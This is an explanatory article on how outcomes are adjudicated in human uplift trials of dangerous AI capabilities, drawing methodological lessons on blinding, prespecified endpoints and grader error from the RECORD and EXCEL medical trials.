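# Adjudicating outcomes in human uplift studies of dangerous AI capabilities

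## What an uplift trial measures and what must be decided about its outcome

A human uplift study measures how much access to an artificial intelligence (AI) system changes what people can do. Researchers recruit volunteers, set them all the same task, and let some use an AI model while the others work with ordinary tools such as internet search. The uplift is the improvement the model causes. If the researchers choose at random who gets the model, the study is a randomised trial, and its groups are called the AI arm and the control arm.

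Many of these studies concern everyday work such as programming or customer service. Others test whether a model would help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Researchers can't let volunteers attempt an attack, so they substitute something safer, such as a written plan, a routine laboratory procedure or an exercise on a practice computer network. Someone then has to decide whether a half-finished plan or a procedure that almost worked counts as success, and the size of the measured uplift depends on that decision.

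### Why researchers test people as well as models

Testing a model by itself is much cheaper than running an uplift trial, but it does not show how much the model helps a person. A developer can give the model a fixed set of questions (a benchmark), score the answers automatically and repeat the test on the next model. Experts can also try to draw dangerous answers out of the model (red-teaming). Benchmarks mostly compare AI systems with each other and predict real-world effects poorly, according to *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Red-teaming often lacks the controlled comparison needed to isolate the model's contribution, and a person may be able to find the same dangerous answer with a simple web search.

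A person working with a model over a long session can do better than a single question and answer would suggest, because they can rephrase, follow up and compare several models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studied novices who worked on computer-based biology tasks for up to 13 hours. On the test with the largest effect, novices with access to large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) scored about four times as high as novices with the internet alone. On several tests, novices with LLMs beat experts.

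Laboratory work requires manual skill as well as knowledge. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study from Los Alamos, described whether AI can improve an unskilled person's practical ability at the bench as the unanswered question, but was too small to answer it. A larger trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. Models of that period did very well on biology benchmarks, yet the trial found no significant difference between the arms in how many people completed the series. The participants' lack of manual skill was only part of the reason. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) examined their transcripts and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice.

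### Which decisions depend on the results

Several AI companies have published policies that tie a model's release to risk thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which stronger protections apply. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document released with the model, describes uplift trials as one source of evidence alongside automated tests, red-teaming and outside assessments. Anthropic may skip the trials for a model that does not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, because the results would be unlikely to change its view of the risk.

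That evidence bears on questions such as whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model can do this, so it treated Mythos 5.1 as though it could and applied matching protections, including automatic filters that screen conversations in real time. Such protections also determine who can use which model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations with beneficial work in those fields must apply for Mythos.

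Amazon used an uplift study in a similar way. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a pre-release test of a model on plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. The findings informed both the safeguards and the terms of deployment.

Governments also use the results. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a state body that tests advanced models, wanted to know how the growing risk of AI-assisted hacking was distributed among non-expert attackers. It commissioned the trial in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, by the research organisation RAND, which recruited 157 participants. The European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and state laws in New York and California require developers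 to report their evaluations publicly. A company may withhold a useful tool if the verdict is too generous to the AI arm, or release a dangerous one if it is too harsh.

### One participant, from assignment to verdict

Suppose a museum wants to know whether an AI assistant helps beginners repair clocks. It recruits 200 adults who have never opened a clock and gives each of them a stopped pendulum clock, a set of tools and a week to repair it. A computer randomly assigns 100 of them to the AI arm, which can use the assistant and the internet, and 100 to the control arm, which can use only the internet.

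Dana, a bus driver, is assigned to the AI arm. She uses the assistant on two evenings and watches repair videos on the others. At the end of the week she starts her clock in front of the museum's camera. It runs for nineteen hours and stops. Dana pushes the pendulum, and the clock runs to the end of the day, finishing ninety seconds slow. Has she repaired the clock?

Whether Dana succeeded depends on what the museum meant by success. An endpoint is the outcome that a trial measures in each participant, and the primary endpoint is the one on which its main conclusion rests. The museum required the clock to run unaided for 24 hours and finish within two minutes of the correct time. It could instead have accepted any clock that ticks on delivery, which Dana's does, or asked a clockmaker to mark the workmanship out of ten. The 24-hour test is close to what an owner wants from a clock, and a camera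 can record the result, but nobody wrote down what "unaided" means.

The museum asks a clockmaker to judge the film. Adjudication means deciding, by a stated rule and from a record of what happened, whether a participant's result counts as the endpoint. If the clockmaker knows that Dana had the assistant, and has hopes or fears about AI, that knowledge may affect how the clockmaker interprets "unaided". The usual protection is blinding, which means keeping participants, staff, assessors or analysts from knowing who was in which arm.

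Dana can't be blinded, because she knows that she is talking to an AI system. What she expects of it may affect how she works, a problem that the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described as hard to remove from uplift trials. The museum can, however, blind the clockmaker who grades her work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such studies, advises stripping identifying details from the work, shuffling its order, using graders who have no other part in the study, and measuring how well they agree. The museum would have to withhold Dana's notebook, which repeatedly mentions the assistant, and show the film to a second clockmaker to measure agreement.

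The museum should also define "unaided" before it sees the results, because doubtful cases may be more common in one arm than the other. Suppose 12 clocks in the AI arm and 10 in the control arm ran the full day untouched and kept time. Another 8, all in the AI arm, needed a push, because the assistant had told its users that a push was normal. The result is 12 against 10 if a push counts as failure, and 20 against 10 if it doesn't. Both definitions are defensible, so a museum that chose between them after seeing these totals could pick whichever result it preferred.

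Prespecification prevents that choice by fixing endpoints, definitions and analyses in a dated document before anyone has seen results by arm. The same guidelines call for a single primary outcome, fixed in advance, and for both versions of the analysis if the researchers later have to change it. Gupta and colleagues also want the threshold and the decision rule fixed, since even a well-controlled comparison is hard to interpret without them. The museum left a gap in its document but can still repair it, as long as nobody has yet matched the films to the arms. It issues a dated ruling that any touch ends the run and applies it to all 200 clocks, which means Dana fails.

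A trial's estimand is a precise statement of the effect it estimates. It specifies the people, the treatment, the alternative, the outcome, and how the analysis handles dropouts and people who break the rules. Dana hardly used the assistant, but her failure still has to be counted in the correct arm. Others in her arm may never have opened the assistant, and someone in the control arm may have consulted a chatbot on a phone. An intention-to-treat analysis counts all of them in the arm to which they were randomly assigned, whatever they did afterwards, and so measures the effect of being offered the assistant.

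The effect among people who used the assistant can be larger than the effect among everyone offered it. The lenient count of 20 against 10 is a gap of 10 percentage points. If only 80 of the 100 people in the AI arm opened the assistant, nobody in the control arm had one, and the offer itself had no effect, the gap among users is 10 divided by 0.8, or 12.5 points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* makes intention-to-treat the main analysis and the effect among users a check on it. For misuse, the effect among users arguably deserves more weight, because a determined attacker would open the assistant.

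There remains the matter of how large a difference should worry or impress anyone. Researchers often report a risk ratio, the success rate in the AI arm divided by the success rate in the control arm. Under the museum's ruling this is 12% divided by 10%, or 1.2, and the difference is 2 percentage points. The two measures can leave very different impressions:

| Success with the assistant | Success without it | Risk ratio | Difference |
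|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2 | 1 percentage point |
| 80% | 40% | 2 | 40 percentage points |

A risk ratio doesn't show how often either group succeeded. According to Transformer's news report *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts were almost five times more likely to write feasible laboratory instructions for a virology task when they had AI. That could mean a rise from 1% to nearly 5% or from 19% to 90%, which would call for quite different responses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the completion rates were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without, a risk ratio of about 0.8 and a difference of 1.4 percentage points in favour of the control arm.

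Chance also makes the result harder to interpret. With 100 people in each arm, a result of 12 against 10 is compatible with a true effect from about 7 points worse to about 11 points better (the 95% confidence interval). Suppose the museum had set a margin of 5 points, the largest effect it would still treat as unimportant. Its trial would neither show that the assistant helps nor rule out a benefit above that margin.

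Unless a study states a margin or threshold, outsiders cannot tell how close its result came to changing the conclusion. In one exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that the participants' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with another Claude model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the model fell short of the company's higher biological threshold, but complained that it was unclear what number would have crossed it.

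### Competing definitions of uplift

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* compares how several organisations use the word "uplift" and finds that their usages contradict one another. RAND counts any increase in human performance that comes from AI access. UK AISI uses the word to mean what bad actors could do with a model in the real world. Anthropic has a similar focus on weapons but gives no methodological definition. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and when it does, it means the change in performance from one model version to the next, with no human participants.

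Other sources use "uplift" differently. Gupta and colleagues use "material uplift" to mean uplift over publicly available tools, and distinguish the help a model gives in writing a plan from scratch ("generative") from the help it gives in improving an existing one ("revisionist"). In Anthropic's red-teaming, experts rate uplift on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). These scores are expert opinions of how useful the model was, not measured differences between two trial arms.

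The word "uplift" also presupposes that AI makes people better at the task, so the guidelines prefer "treatment effect". Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer but keep it as the established label. For a randomised trial, the most workable definition of uplift is how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task compared with ordinary tools such as internet search. This improvement may be zero or negative.

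Even if studies agreed on what "uplift" means, their estimates would not be interchangeable, because existing studies range from written tests to laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against comparing the estimates directly. It recommends measuring information finding, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure separately. It also recommends separate results for each type of user, since a lone amateur and a state laboratory start with very different skills and resources.

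### Why medicine is the usual model

Randomised trials began in medical research, which has spent decades developing standards to keep bias out of them. People who design uplift trials borrow from two medical checklists, SPIRIT for planning a trial and CONSORT for reporting one, both of which have extensions for medical AI. The medical standards don't fit uplift trials perfectly, because volunteers in the control arm can open a chatbot, whereas control patients in a drug trial probably won't get hold of the drug.

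Clinical researchers also face Dana's problem. For example, when a patient collapses at home and the hospital notes are incomplete, someone has to decide whether the patient had a heart attack. A few hundred such decisions can determine whether the drug being tested looks safe, and the people making them may know which drug each patient took.

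## The RECORD trial and blinded adjudication committees

Rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, is a pill for type 2 diabetes that once earned its maker, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), an estimated $3 billion a year. It lowers blood sugar, but when European regulators approved it in 2000, they had no long-term study of its effects on the heart. According to Cohen's *Rosiglitazone* (2010), they required GSK to run one, which was named RECORD.

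RECORD was an open-label trial, so patients and their doctors knew which drugs each patient was taking, just as people in an uplift trial know whether they have an AI model. To keep this knowledge from biasing the result, a committee of physicians who did not know who was taking which drugs decided which events counted. Regulators later had a second committee repeat the work, so RECORD shows what a blinded committee can and can't correct.

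### The design and the 2009 result

*Rosiglitazone evaluated for cardiovascular outcomes in oral agent combination therapy* (Home, Pocock and colleagues, 2009) reported the final results of the RECORD trial. The trial randomly assigned 2,220 people to a combination that included rosiglitazone and 2,227 to a combination of two older drugs, metformin and a sulfonylurea. Researchers followed them for five and a half years on average. The primary endpoint was death or hospital admission from a cardiovascular cause.

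In each arm 14.5% of patients met that endpoint, 321 with rosiglitazone and 323 without. The hazard ratio, which compares how fast events accumulate in the two arms and equals 1 when the rates are the same, was 0.99, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.16. RECORD was a non-inferiority trial: its purpose was to show that rosiglitazone was not much worse than the alternative. GSK had set the margin at a hazard ratio of 1.20, and the whole interval lay below it. (For later diabetes drugs the US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, set limits of 1.8 before marketing and 1.3 afterwards, as Pouwels and van Grootheest (2012), in *The rosiglitazone decision process at FDA and EMA*, explain.)

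Heart attacks were the greater worry, because a 2007 analysis that pooled GSK's earlier studies had linked rosiglitazone to more of them. RECORD counted 64 patients with a heart attack in the rosiglitazone arm and 56 in the other, a hazard ratio of 1.14. The confidence interval ran from 0.80 to 1.63, so the result neither confirmed the increased risk nor ruled it out. With so few heart attacks, the handling of a few patients' files could change the conclusion.

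### The dispute over which cases reached the committee

Thomas Marciniak, a medical officer at the FDA, reviewed 549 patients' case files and presented his findings to an FDA advisory meeting in July 2010. He counted 70 serious problems, such as missing information and missed endpoints, and judged that they favoured rosiglitazone by four to one. In eight cases the trial's staff had failed to send a possible event to the committee, and all eight patients were taking rosiglitazone.

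Marciniak calculated that about 15 more heart attacks in the rosiglitazone arm would have made the increase statistically significant. The count in that arm would have risen from 64 to 79, against 56 in the control arm. Since the arms were almost equal in size, the risk ratio would have been about 1.4.

His complaint was mostly about the steps before the committee met. The committee's physicians were blinded, but they saw only the files that a contractor prepared from site doctors' reports of deaths and hospital admissions. A site doctor who knew that a patient was on rosiglitazone could, without being dishonest, be slower to admit the patient or to report chest pain as a possible heart attack. Admission was itself part of the primary endpoint, so an unblinded decision could affect the result before the committee reviewed the case.

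Marciniak's own count of 70 problems in 549 files is not an estimate for the whole trial, because only 100 of the files were a random sample. The adjudication of the rest had already been disputed. Health Imaging's *Avandia meeting concludes with 'mixed-bag'; restrictions suggested* reports that Ellis Unger, a senior FDA official, took the concerns seriously but called the evidence of bias "exploratory" at best. GSK replied that some 1,600 events had gone to adjudication, and that an FDA inspection had found nothing pervasive enough to undermine the data.

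Three years later, Karen Mahoney, another FDA reviewer, wrote that Marciniak had presented his analysis as blinded although the case reviews were not, according to BioCentury's *FDA considering lifting Avandia REMS* (2013). He appeared to have blacked out the treatment names himself and then judged the same files. The four-to-one ratio, his measure of bias in other people's unblinded decisions, therefore came from an unblinded review too.

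In September 2010 the European regulator suspended rosiglitazone and the FDA restricted its use. The FDA also ordered GSK to pay for an independent review of every death and every suspected heart attack and stroke in RECORD. The Duke Clinical Research Institute, an academic centre, did the review.

### How a clinical events committee works

Cardiologists call an adjudication committee of this kind a clinical events committee. Its procedure has to find every possible event, gather the evidence, conceal which treatment each patient received, and produce a verdict that doesn't depend on one person's opinion. *Methodology of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Lopes, Dickerson and colleagues, 2013) describes how Duke did this and publishes the committee's written charter.

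The process starts with a trigger, a sign in the records that an event may have happened. Duke's staff wrote a program that searched the trial database for suspicious terms, with a deliberately low threshold. A low threshold creates a lot of work, but it keeps people who know the patient's treatment from making the first decision about which events to flag. Coordinators then read the paper forms for anything the program had missed. The charter also covered reports that site doctors had entered and later deleted, which the database's audit trail preserved. The program and the coordinators flagged 2,101 suspected heart attacks and 496 suspected strokes. Many were duplicates, and 1,474 suspected heart attacks and 422 suspected strokes went forward. The physicians confirmed 137 heart attacks and 119 strokes.

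The coordinators built a dossier for each suspected event. For a heart attack, this would ideally contain the hospital's discharge summary, heart tracings from before and during the event, and blood tests for heart damage. When something was missing, they asked the hospital for it, up to twice. They sent 127 requests about deaths. Hospitals didn't answer 43 of them and had nothing more to provide for 61. The other 23 produced new information, which changed seven verdicts from an unknown cause of death to a known one.

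GSK redacted patients' identities and the names of their treatments before it released the documents, and Duke's coordinators checked each file and redacted anything GSK had missed. They also removed every mention of other drugs for lowering blood sugar, because these could reveal which arm of the trial a patient was in. A written plan from an uplift trial may contain similar clues, such as a chatbot's characteristic phrasing, even after someone has deleted every mention of the model.

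Two physicians then read the file independently and applied the written definition of the event. Their verdict stood if they agreed. Otherwise, at least three physicians met, reached a decision by consensus and recorded their reasons. A neurologist had to help review suspected strokes. Nobody who worked for GSK or had sat on the original committee took part, and the treatment codes stayed in a locked folder until the physicians had finished.

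Finally, physicians who did not know the first verdict re-read a random sample of the files. Among 100 heart attack and stroke files, they found one serious disagreement, over how to classify an event. Among 25 deaths they found two, both in the first ten files they checked, and in both they changed the cause from sudden cardiac death to unknown. The charter required the sample to be weighted towards early cases so that the committee could correct repeated mistakes before they affected later ones.

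Such checks need to include rejected cases. When feedback from the FDA led to a second review of TECOS, a trial of another diabetes drug, Scirica, Im and colleagues (2022) re-examined potential events that the first committee had decided were not endpoints (*Re‐adjudication of the Trial Evaluating Cardiovascular Outcomes with Sitagliptin (TECOS)*). If second readers in an uplift trial check only the attempts marked as successes, they will miss any success that the first reader wrongly marked as a failure. The laboratory trial of 153 novices also used a three-member committee.

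### What changed when Duke judged the cases again

Duke's committee and the original committee often disagreed about individual patients but almost never about how the drugs compared. *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) reports the figures below, which are the number of patients with each outcome, with rosiglitazone first. Both committees applied the original definitions.

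| Outcome | Original committee | Hazard ratio | Duke committee | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular or unexplained death | 60 v 71 | 0.84 | 88 v 96 | 0.90 |
| Heart attack | 64 v 56 | 1.14 | 68 v 60 | 1.13 |
| Stroke | 46 v 63 | 0.72 | 50 v 63 | 0.79 |
| Any of these three | 154 v 165 | 0.93 | 181 v 188 | 0.95 |
| Death from any cause | 136 v 157 | 0.86 | 139 v 160 | 0.86 |

The two committees both classified 251 deaths and disagreed about the cause of 52 (21%). Duke attributed 184 deaths to a cardiovascular or unknown cause, 40% more than the 131 in the original analysis. Much of the gap arose because, when a patient with cancer died and the file held no recent information, the original physicians tended to attribute the death to the cancer, while Duke's tended to call the cause unknown. The trial's rules counted unknown causes as cardiovascular, so this choice determined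 whether the death counted toward the endpoint.

The hazard ratio hardly moved because the extra deaths fell almost equally on the two arms, 28 with rosiglitazone and 25 without. One committee can be much stricter or more lenient than another and still produce the same comparison if it treats both arms alike. The absolute rates are less robust, because the two groups of adjudicators would have given quite different estimates of how many diabetic patients die of heart disease.

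Changing the definitions made little difference either. Duke also applied newer FDA definitions, which did not require a patient to have been in hospital. These added 14 heart attacks and 4 strokes to the count, and the hazard ratio for the combined outcome rose from 0.95 to 0.97.

All this is good evidence that the original committee did not favour rosiglitazone when it judged events, but much weaker evidence about how sites reported events before adjudication. Duke worked mainly from the same records, and its search for lost patients added only 328 person-years of follow-up to a total of 25,833, about 1%. Duke's physicians considered the information sufficient for 94% of strokes and 78% of heart attacks, but for fewer than half of the deaths. Mahaffey and colleagues acknowledged that they could not remove other biases from the open-label design, and that nobody knows how many events the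 sites never reported.

FDA staff drew much the same distinction when an advisory panel met in June 2013. MDedge's *FDA panel starts review of rosiglitazone CV data* reports that Preston Dunnmon, a medical reviewer, called the new adjudication well executed and saw no convincing evidence that anyone had manipulated the outcomes. Marciniak still objected that the adjudication was not truly independent and had collected little new information. NEJM's *With One Big Exception FDA Reviewers Back More Benign View of Avandia* (2013) quotes a reviewer who accepted Duke's analysis of the deaths but thought that no amount of rigour could make up for a weak design. The reviewer was most concerned about non-fatal events, which are easier to miss than deaths because somebody has to notice and report them. Three senior officials called the mortality data reassuring.

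The FDA then removed some of the restrictions on rosiglitazone, as its expert panels had advised (FDA, 2013), and ended the remaining risk programme two years later (FDA, 2015).

In an uplift trial, work that never reaches the graders is the equivalent of an unreported heart attack. Suppose a model makes half-finished plans look complete, so participants who have it submit theirs, while participants without it give up and submit nothing. Even perfectly blinded graders would then be comparing work that was selected differently in each group. A trial can avoid much of this problem by collecting work from everyone at a fixed time and deciding beforehand how to count missing submissions.

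### Whether blinding the assessor changes the result

Both RECORD committees were blinded, so the trial can't show how much difference blinding makes. Three large reviews have tried to measure it, with conflicting results.

The strongest evidence for a large effect comes from *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012), which examined 21 trials that had used both blinded and unblinded assessors for the same yes-or-no outcome. The odds ratio (the odds of the outcome in one arm divided by the odds in the other) was on average 36% more favourable to the treatment when the assessors knew who had received it, with a wide confidence interval of 4% to 57%. Most of the outcomes called for judgement, such as how well a patient could function. Misclassifying the outcomes of typically just 3% of the patients in a trial was enough to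 produce the exaggeration.

Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues (2016) found a different result in *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment on treatment effect estimates*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that synthesises medical evidence. Across 47 trials with about 275,000 patients, the effects calculated from the committees' verdicts and from the local doctors' verdicts were the same on average (ratio 1.00, interval 0.97 to 1.04). This estimate is precise, but it doesn't measure how well committees correct the bias of unblinded doctors, because in many of these trials the local doctors were blinded too.

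The MetaBLIND study, published by Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) as *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, compared blinded and unblinded trials of similar treatments. Across 46 meta-analyses with subjective outcomes, it found no average difference in estimated treatment effects between trials with blinded assessors and trials with unblinded ones. The ratio between the two was 1.01, with an interval of 0.86 to 1.18 that allows for a moderate bias in either direction. The two groups of trials may also differ in size, quality or patients, and such differences can hide a bias or make one appear where there is none.

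The 2012 review has the cleanest comparison because both kinds of assessor worked within the same trials. Those trials may not be typical, though, since researchers are more likely to pay for two sets of assessors when they already suspect a problem. Together, the reviews don't justify a standard correction for unblinded grading. They do suggest that a committee adds little when the outcome is clear and the local assessors are blinded, but that an unblinded assessor with a loosely defined outcome can seriously distort the results. An expert who decides whether a novice's plan is "feasible" is in the second situation, and removing names from a document takes little effort compared with running the trial.

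### Measuring agreement between two readers

Researchers usually report how well their readers agree, but the plain percentage can overstate their agreement. Suppose two readers grade 100 outputs from an uplift trial. Both pass the same 10 and fail the same 80. Of the other 10, each reader passes 5 that the other fails. They therefore agree on 90% of the outputs.

Most of that agreement would happen by chance, because most outputs are failures. Each reader passes 15 and fails 85. If they handed out those verdicts at random, both would pass an output 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of the time and both would fail one 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of the time, so they would agree on 74.5%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, asks how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the readers covered:

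kappa = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. If the same readers had both passed 45 outputs, both failed 45 and disagreed on 10, with each passing five of those, they would again agree on 90%, but chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.80. The lower kappa in the first example reflects a real problem with rare successes. The readers disagreed on 10 of the 20 outputs that at least one of them passed, and those 10 could decide the trial.

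Kappa measures agreement between readers, not whether they are right or fair to both arms. Two experts who are equally impressed by fluent text will agree with each other and make the same mistakes. In the 2012 review, errors in about 3% of patients were enough to bias a trial, and kappa can still be high at that error rate.

### How wrong verdicts distort a risk ratio

Even a fair grader can make a real effect look smaller. The grader's accuracy is described by its sensitivity, the share of true successes it passes, and its specificity, the share of true failures it fails. For example, a grader might have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 in a study where 10% of the control arm and 20% of the AI arm truly succeed.

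In a control arm of 100 people, 10 truly succeed, and the grader passes 8 of them. The grader also wrongly passes 5% of the 90 true failures, or 4.5 on average, so the recorded success rate is 12.5%. In an AI arm of the same size, 20 people truly succeed. The grader passes 16 of them and 4 of the 80 true failures, so the recorded success rate is 20%. The true risk ratio is 2.0, but the recorded ratio is 20 divided by 12.5, or 1.6.

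The false passes cause all of the shrinkage. A grader who missed a fifth of the successes but never passed a failure would record 8% and 16%, and the ratio would still be 2.0. False passes add a similar amount to both arms, and adding a similar amount to two numbers brings their ratio closer to 1. The rarer true success is, the more failures there are to pass by mistake, and the larger the false passes loom beside the genuine ones. The same grader has very different effects at different success rates:

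| True rates, control and AI | Recorded rates | True risk ratio | Recorded risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 80% | 35% and 65% | 2.0 | 1.86 |
| 10% and 20% | 12.5% and 20% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1% and 2% | 5.75% and 6.5% | 2.0 | 1.13 |

In the last row, a model that doubles people's chances looks almost useless. This matters for safety decisions because random grading errors pull the result towards "no uplift", which is the reassuring answer. RECORD had the same problem, because careless classification tends to help the company's case in a trial that sets out to show that two drugs are about equally safe.

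A second reader can repair much of the damage. If an output must pass both readers, and their errors are independent, they pass a failed output only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. Sensitivity falls to 0.64. The recorded rates become about 6.6% and 13%, which brings the ratio back up to 1.96, but the difference between the arms shrinks from 10 percentage points to about 6.4. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since two experts may well miss the same plausible mistake.

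Errors that depend on the arm are worse than errors that are equally common in both arms, because they can produce an apparent effect where there is none. Suppose the model has no effect and 10% of each arm truly succeeds. A grader who knows the arms and expects AI-assisted work to be good passes 80% of the true successes in both arms, but also wrongly passes 10% of the failures in the AI arm and 5% in the control arm. The recorded success rates are 17% and 12.5%, a risk ratio of 1.36. A grader who distrusts AI could hide a real effect in the same way. Blinding is meant to prevent errors that depend on the arm. It does nothing about errors that are equally common in both, which call for clearer definitions and better evidence.

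### AI systems as adjudicators

Committees are slow and expensive, and medical researchers have begun to test whether AI can do part of the reading. Developers trained one system, ADAPT-CEC, to classify heart attacks, strokes and heart failure using records from ODYSSEY OUTCOMES, a trial of a cholesterol drug. They then gave it 20 example cases for each type of event in a different trial, EUCLID, and had it classify 13,885 suspected events there. In results from 2026, they compared it with GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023, and with a hybrid in which people judged the 30% of cases where ADAPT-CEC's classifications were least certain. They treated the human committee's verdicts as the correct answers.

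| Adjudicator | Endpoints correctly identified | Non-endpoints correctly rejected | Hazard ratio for the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee | reference | reference | 1.02 |
| ADAPT-CEC alone | 86.4% | 99.4% | 0.98 |
| ADAPT-CEC with people | 95.6% | 99.6% | 1.04 |
| GPT-4 | 76.3% | 99.8% | 1.06 |

GPT-4 missed almost a quarter of the events, yet its hazard ratio was close to the committee's. An adjudicator that rarely accepts a false event can miss many real ones with little effect on the comparison, as long as it misses the same proportion in both arms. For example, with a sensitivity of 0.763 and a specificity of 0.998, true success rates of 10% and 20% would appear as about 7.8% and 15.4%, a ratio of 1.97 instead of 2.

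EUCLID was an easy test in one respect, because its two drugs performed almost identically. Random errors push a result towards no difference, so they could hardly have changed this result. A trial with a large true effect would better show whether an AI adjudicator preserves it. The reference standard is also imperfect. If two experienced committees can disagree about the cause of one death in five, some of the system's apparent errors may be cases where the human verdict was doubtful. The hybrid was also less accurate on average for heart attacks than for cardiovascular deaths, scoring 0.80 against 0.94 on a measure that penalises both missed and false events and has a maximum of 1.

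## The EXCEL trial, prespecified definitions and composite endpoints

Newer definitions of a heart attack barely changed the comparison between the drugs in RECORD. In EXCEL, a trial of two treatments for a narrowed heart artery, a different definition reversed the comparison for heart attacks around the time of treatment and made the overall result unfavorable to one of the treatments. The dispute was mostly about the definition the adjudication committee had to use, and much less about how the committee applied it.

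EXCEL enrolled patients with left main coronary disease, a narrowing of an artery that supplies a large part of the heart muscle. A cardiologist can hold the artery open with a stent, a tiny tube inserted through a blood vessel, or a surgeon can sew in a bypass around the narrowing. Between 2010 and 2014 the investigators randomly assigned 948 patients to stents and 957 to surgery. Abbott, which made the stents, paid for the trial. The primary endpoint was an any-of composite of death, stroke or heart attack. The trial was open-label, as RECORD was, and an independent committee judged the events from hospital documents.

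### Similar totals from different events

EXCEL was also a non-inferiority trial, with a margin of 4.2 percentage points for the difference in the composite. At three years the difference was 0.7 points and its upper confidence limit was 4.0, so stents narrowly met the criterion for non-inferiority. The table gives the percentage of patients with each outcome.

| Outcome | Stents, 3 years | Surgery, 3 years | Stents, 5 years | Surgery, 5 years |
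|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, stroke or heart attack | 15.4 | 14.7 | 22.0 | 19.2 |
| Death from any cause | 8.2 | 5.9 | 13.0 | 9.9 |
| Stroke | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Heart attack | 8.0 | 8.3 | 10.6 | 9.1 |

The totals at three years were similar because large differences between the arms cancelled out. The stent arm had 18 more deaths than the surgery arm and 14 more patients with a spontaneous heart attack (one unrelated to the procedure). The surgery arm had 6 more patients with a stroke and 21 more with a procedural heart attack (one caused by the treatment). Surgery had worse results than stents in the first month but better results afterwards. If procedural heart attacks had not been counted, the trial would have looked much less favourable to stents.

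By five years the difference in the composite had grown to 2.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.9 to 6.5. The investigators reported no significant difference between the treatments. David Taggart, a surgeon who had chaired the trial's surgical committee, took his name off the paper because he thought it played down the deaths. Taggart (2020), in *Response by David Taggart, MD, PhD to the EXCEL Statement*, also objected that the investigators had changed the statistical test. At three years they had tested whether the interval excluded a difference of 4.2 points, and at five years whether it excluded zero. The five-year interval contains both numbers, so the data did not establish a difference. "No significant difference" leaves out that they also did not rule out a difference larger than the original margin.

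Critics disagree about whether this broke the protocol. *New Revelations Ignite the EXCEL Affair and Expose the Distortion of Science* (Gomes, Albuquerque and Almeida, 2020) describes the new test as contrary to the original protocol. The three surgeons who wrote this editorial wanted the journal to retract the EXCEL paper temporarily. Taggart writes that the protocol did not specify a five-year analysis. If he is right, the investigators filled a gap after they knew the three-year results. They had chosen the 4.2-point margin for three years of follow-up and an expected event rate of 11%. A wider margin might have been reasonable for five years, but they would have needed to set it in advance.

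Gomes and colleagues also cite a Bayesian reanalysis by the epidemiologist James Brophy. He estimated a 95% probability that stents led to more primary events, and an 87% probability that they led to more than one extra event per 100 patients.

### Two rules for the same blood test

Both treatments can injure the heart muscle, which releases an enzyme called CK-MB into the blood. A small rise is common and may do no lasting harm, so a trial needs a rule for when the injury counts as a heart attack. For both stents and surgery, EXCEL's protocol required CK-MB to exceed ten times the upper limit of normal, or five times if a heart tracing or scan also showed damage. The Universal Definition, which several international cardiology societies had agreed on, counts smaller rises but requires supporting evidence of injury, and its criteria differ between the two treatments.

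Suppose a patient's CK-MB reaches twelve times the upper reference limit after bypass surgery, and no ECG or scan shows evidence of a heart attack. The EXCEL protocol counts this as a heart attack, but the Universal Definition does not. Two physicians, each correctly applying a different definition, could agree on every fact in the file and still reach opposite verdicts. Blinding them or adding a third reader would not resolve the disagreement.

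The EXCEL leadership (2019) argued that the Universal Definition would miss heart attacks after surgery. A surgical patient may be on a ventilator and unable to report chest pain, bandages interfere with heart tracings, and doctors almost never scan the heart afterwards. Much of the supporting evidence the definition requires would therefore be missing more often in the surgical arm. A blood test at fixed times avoids that problem.

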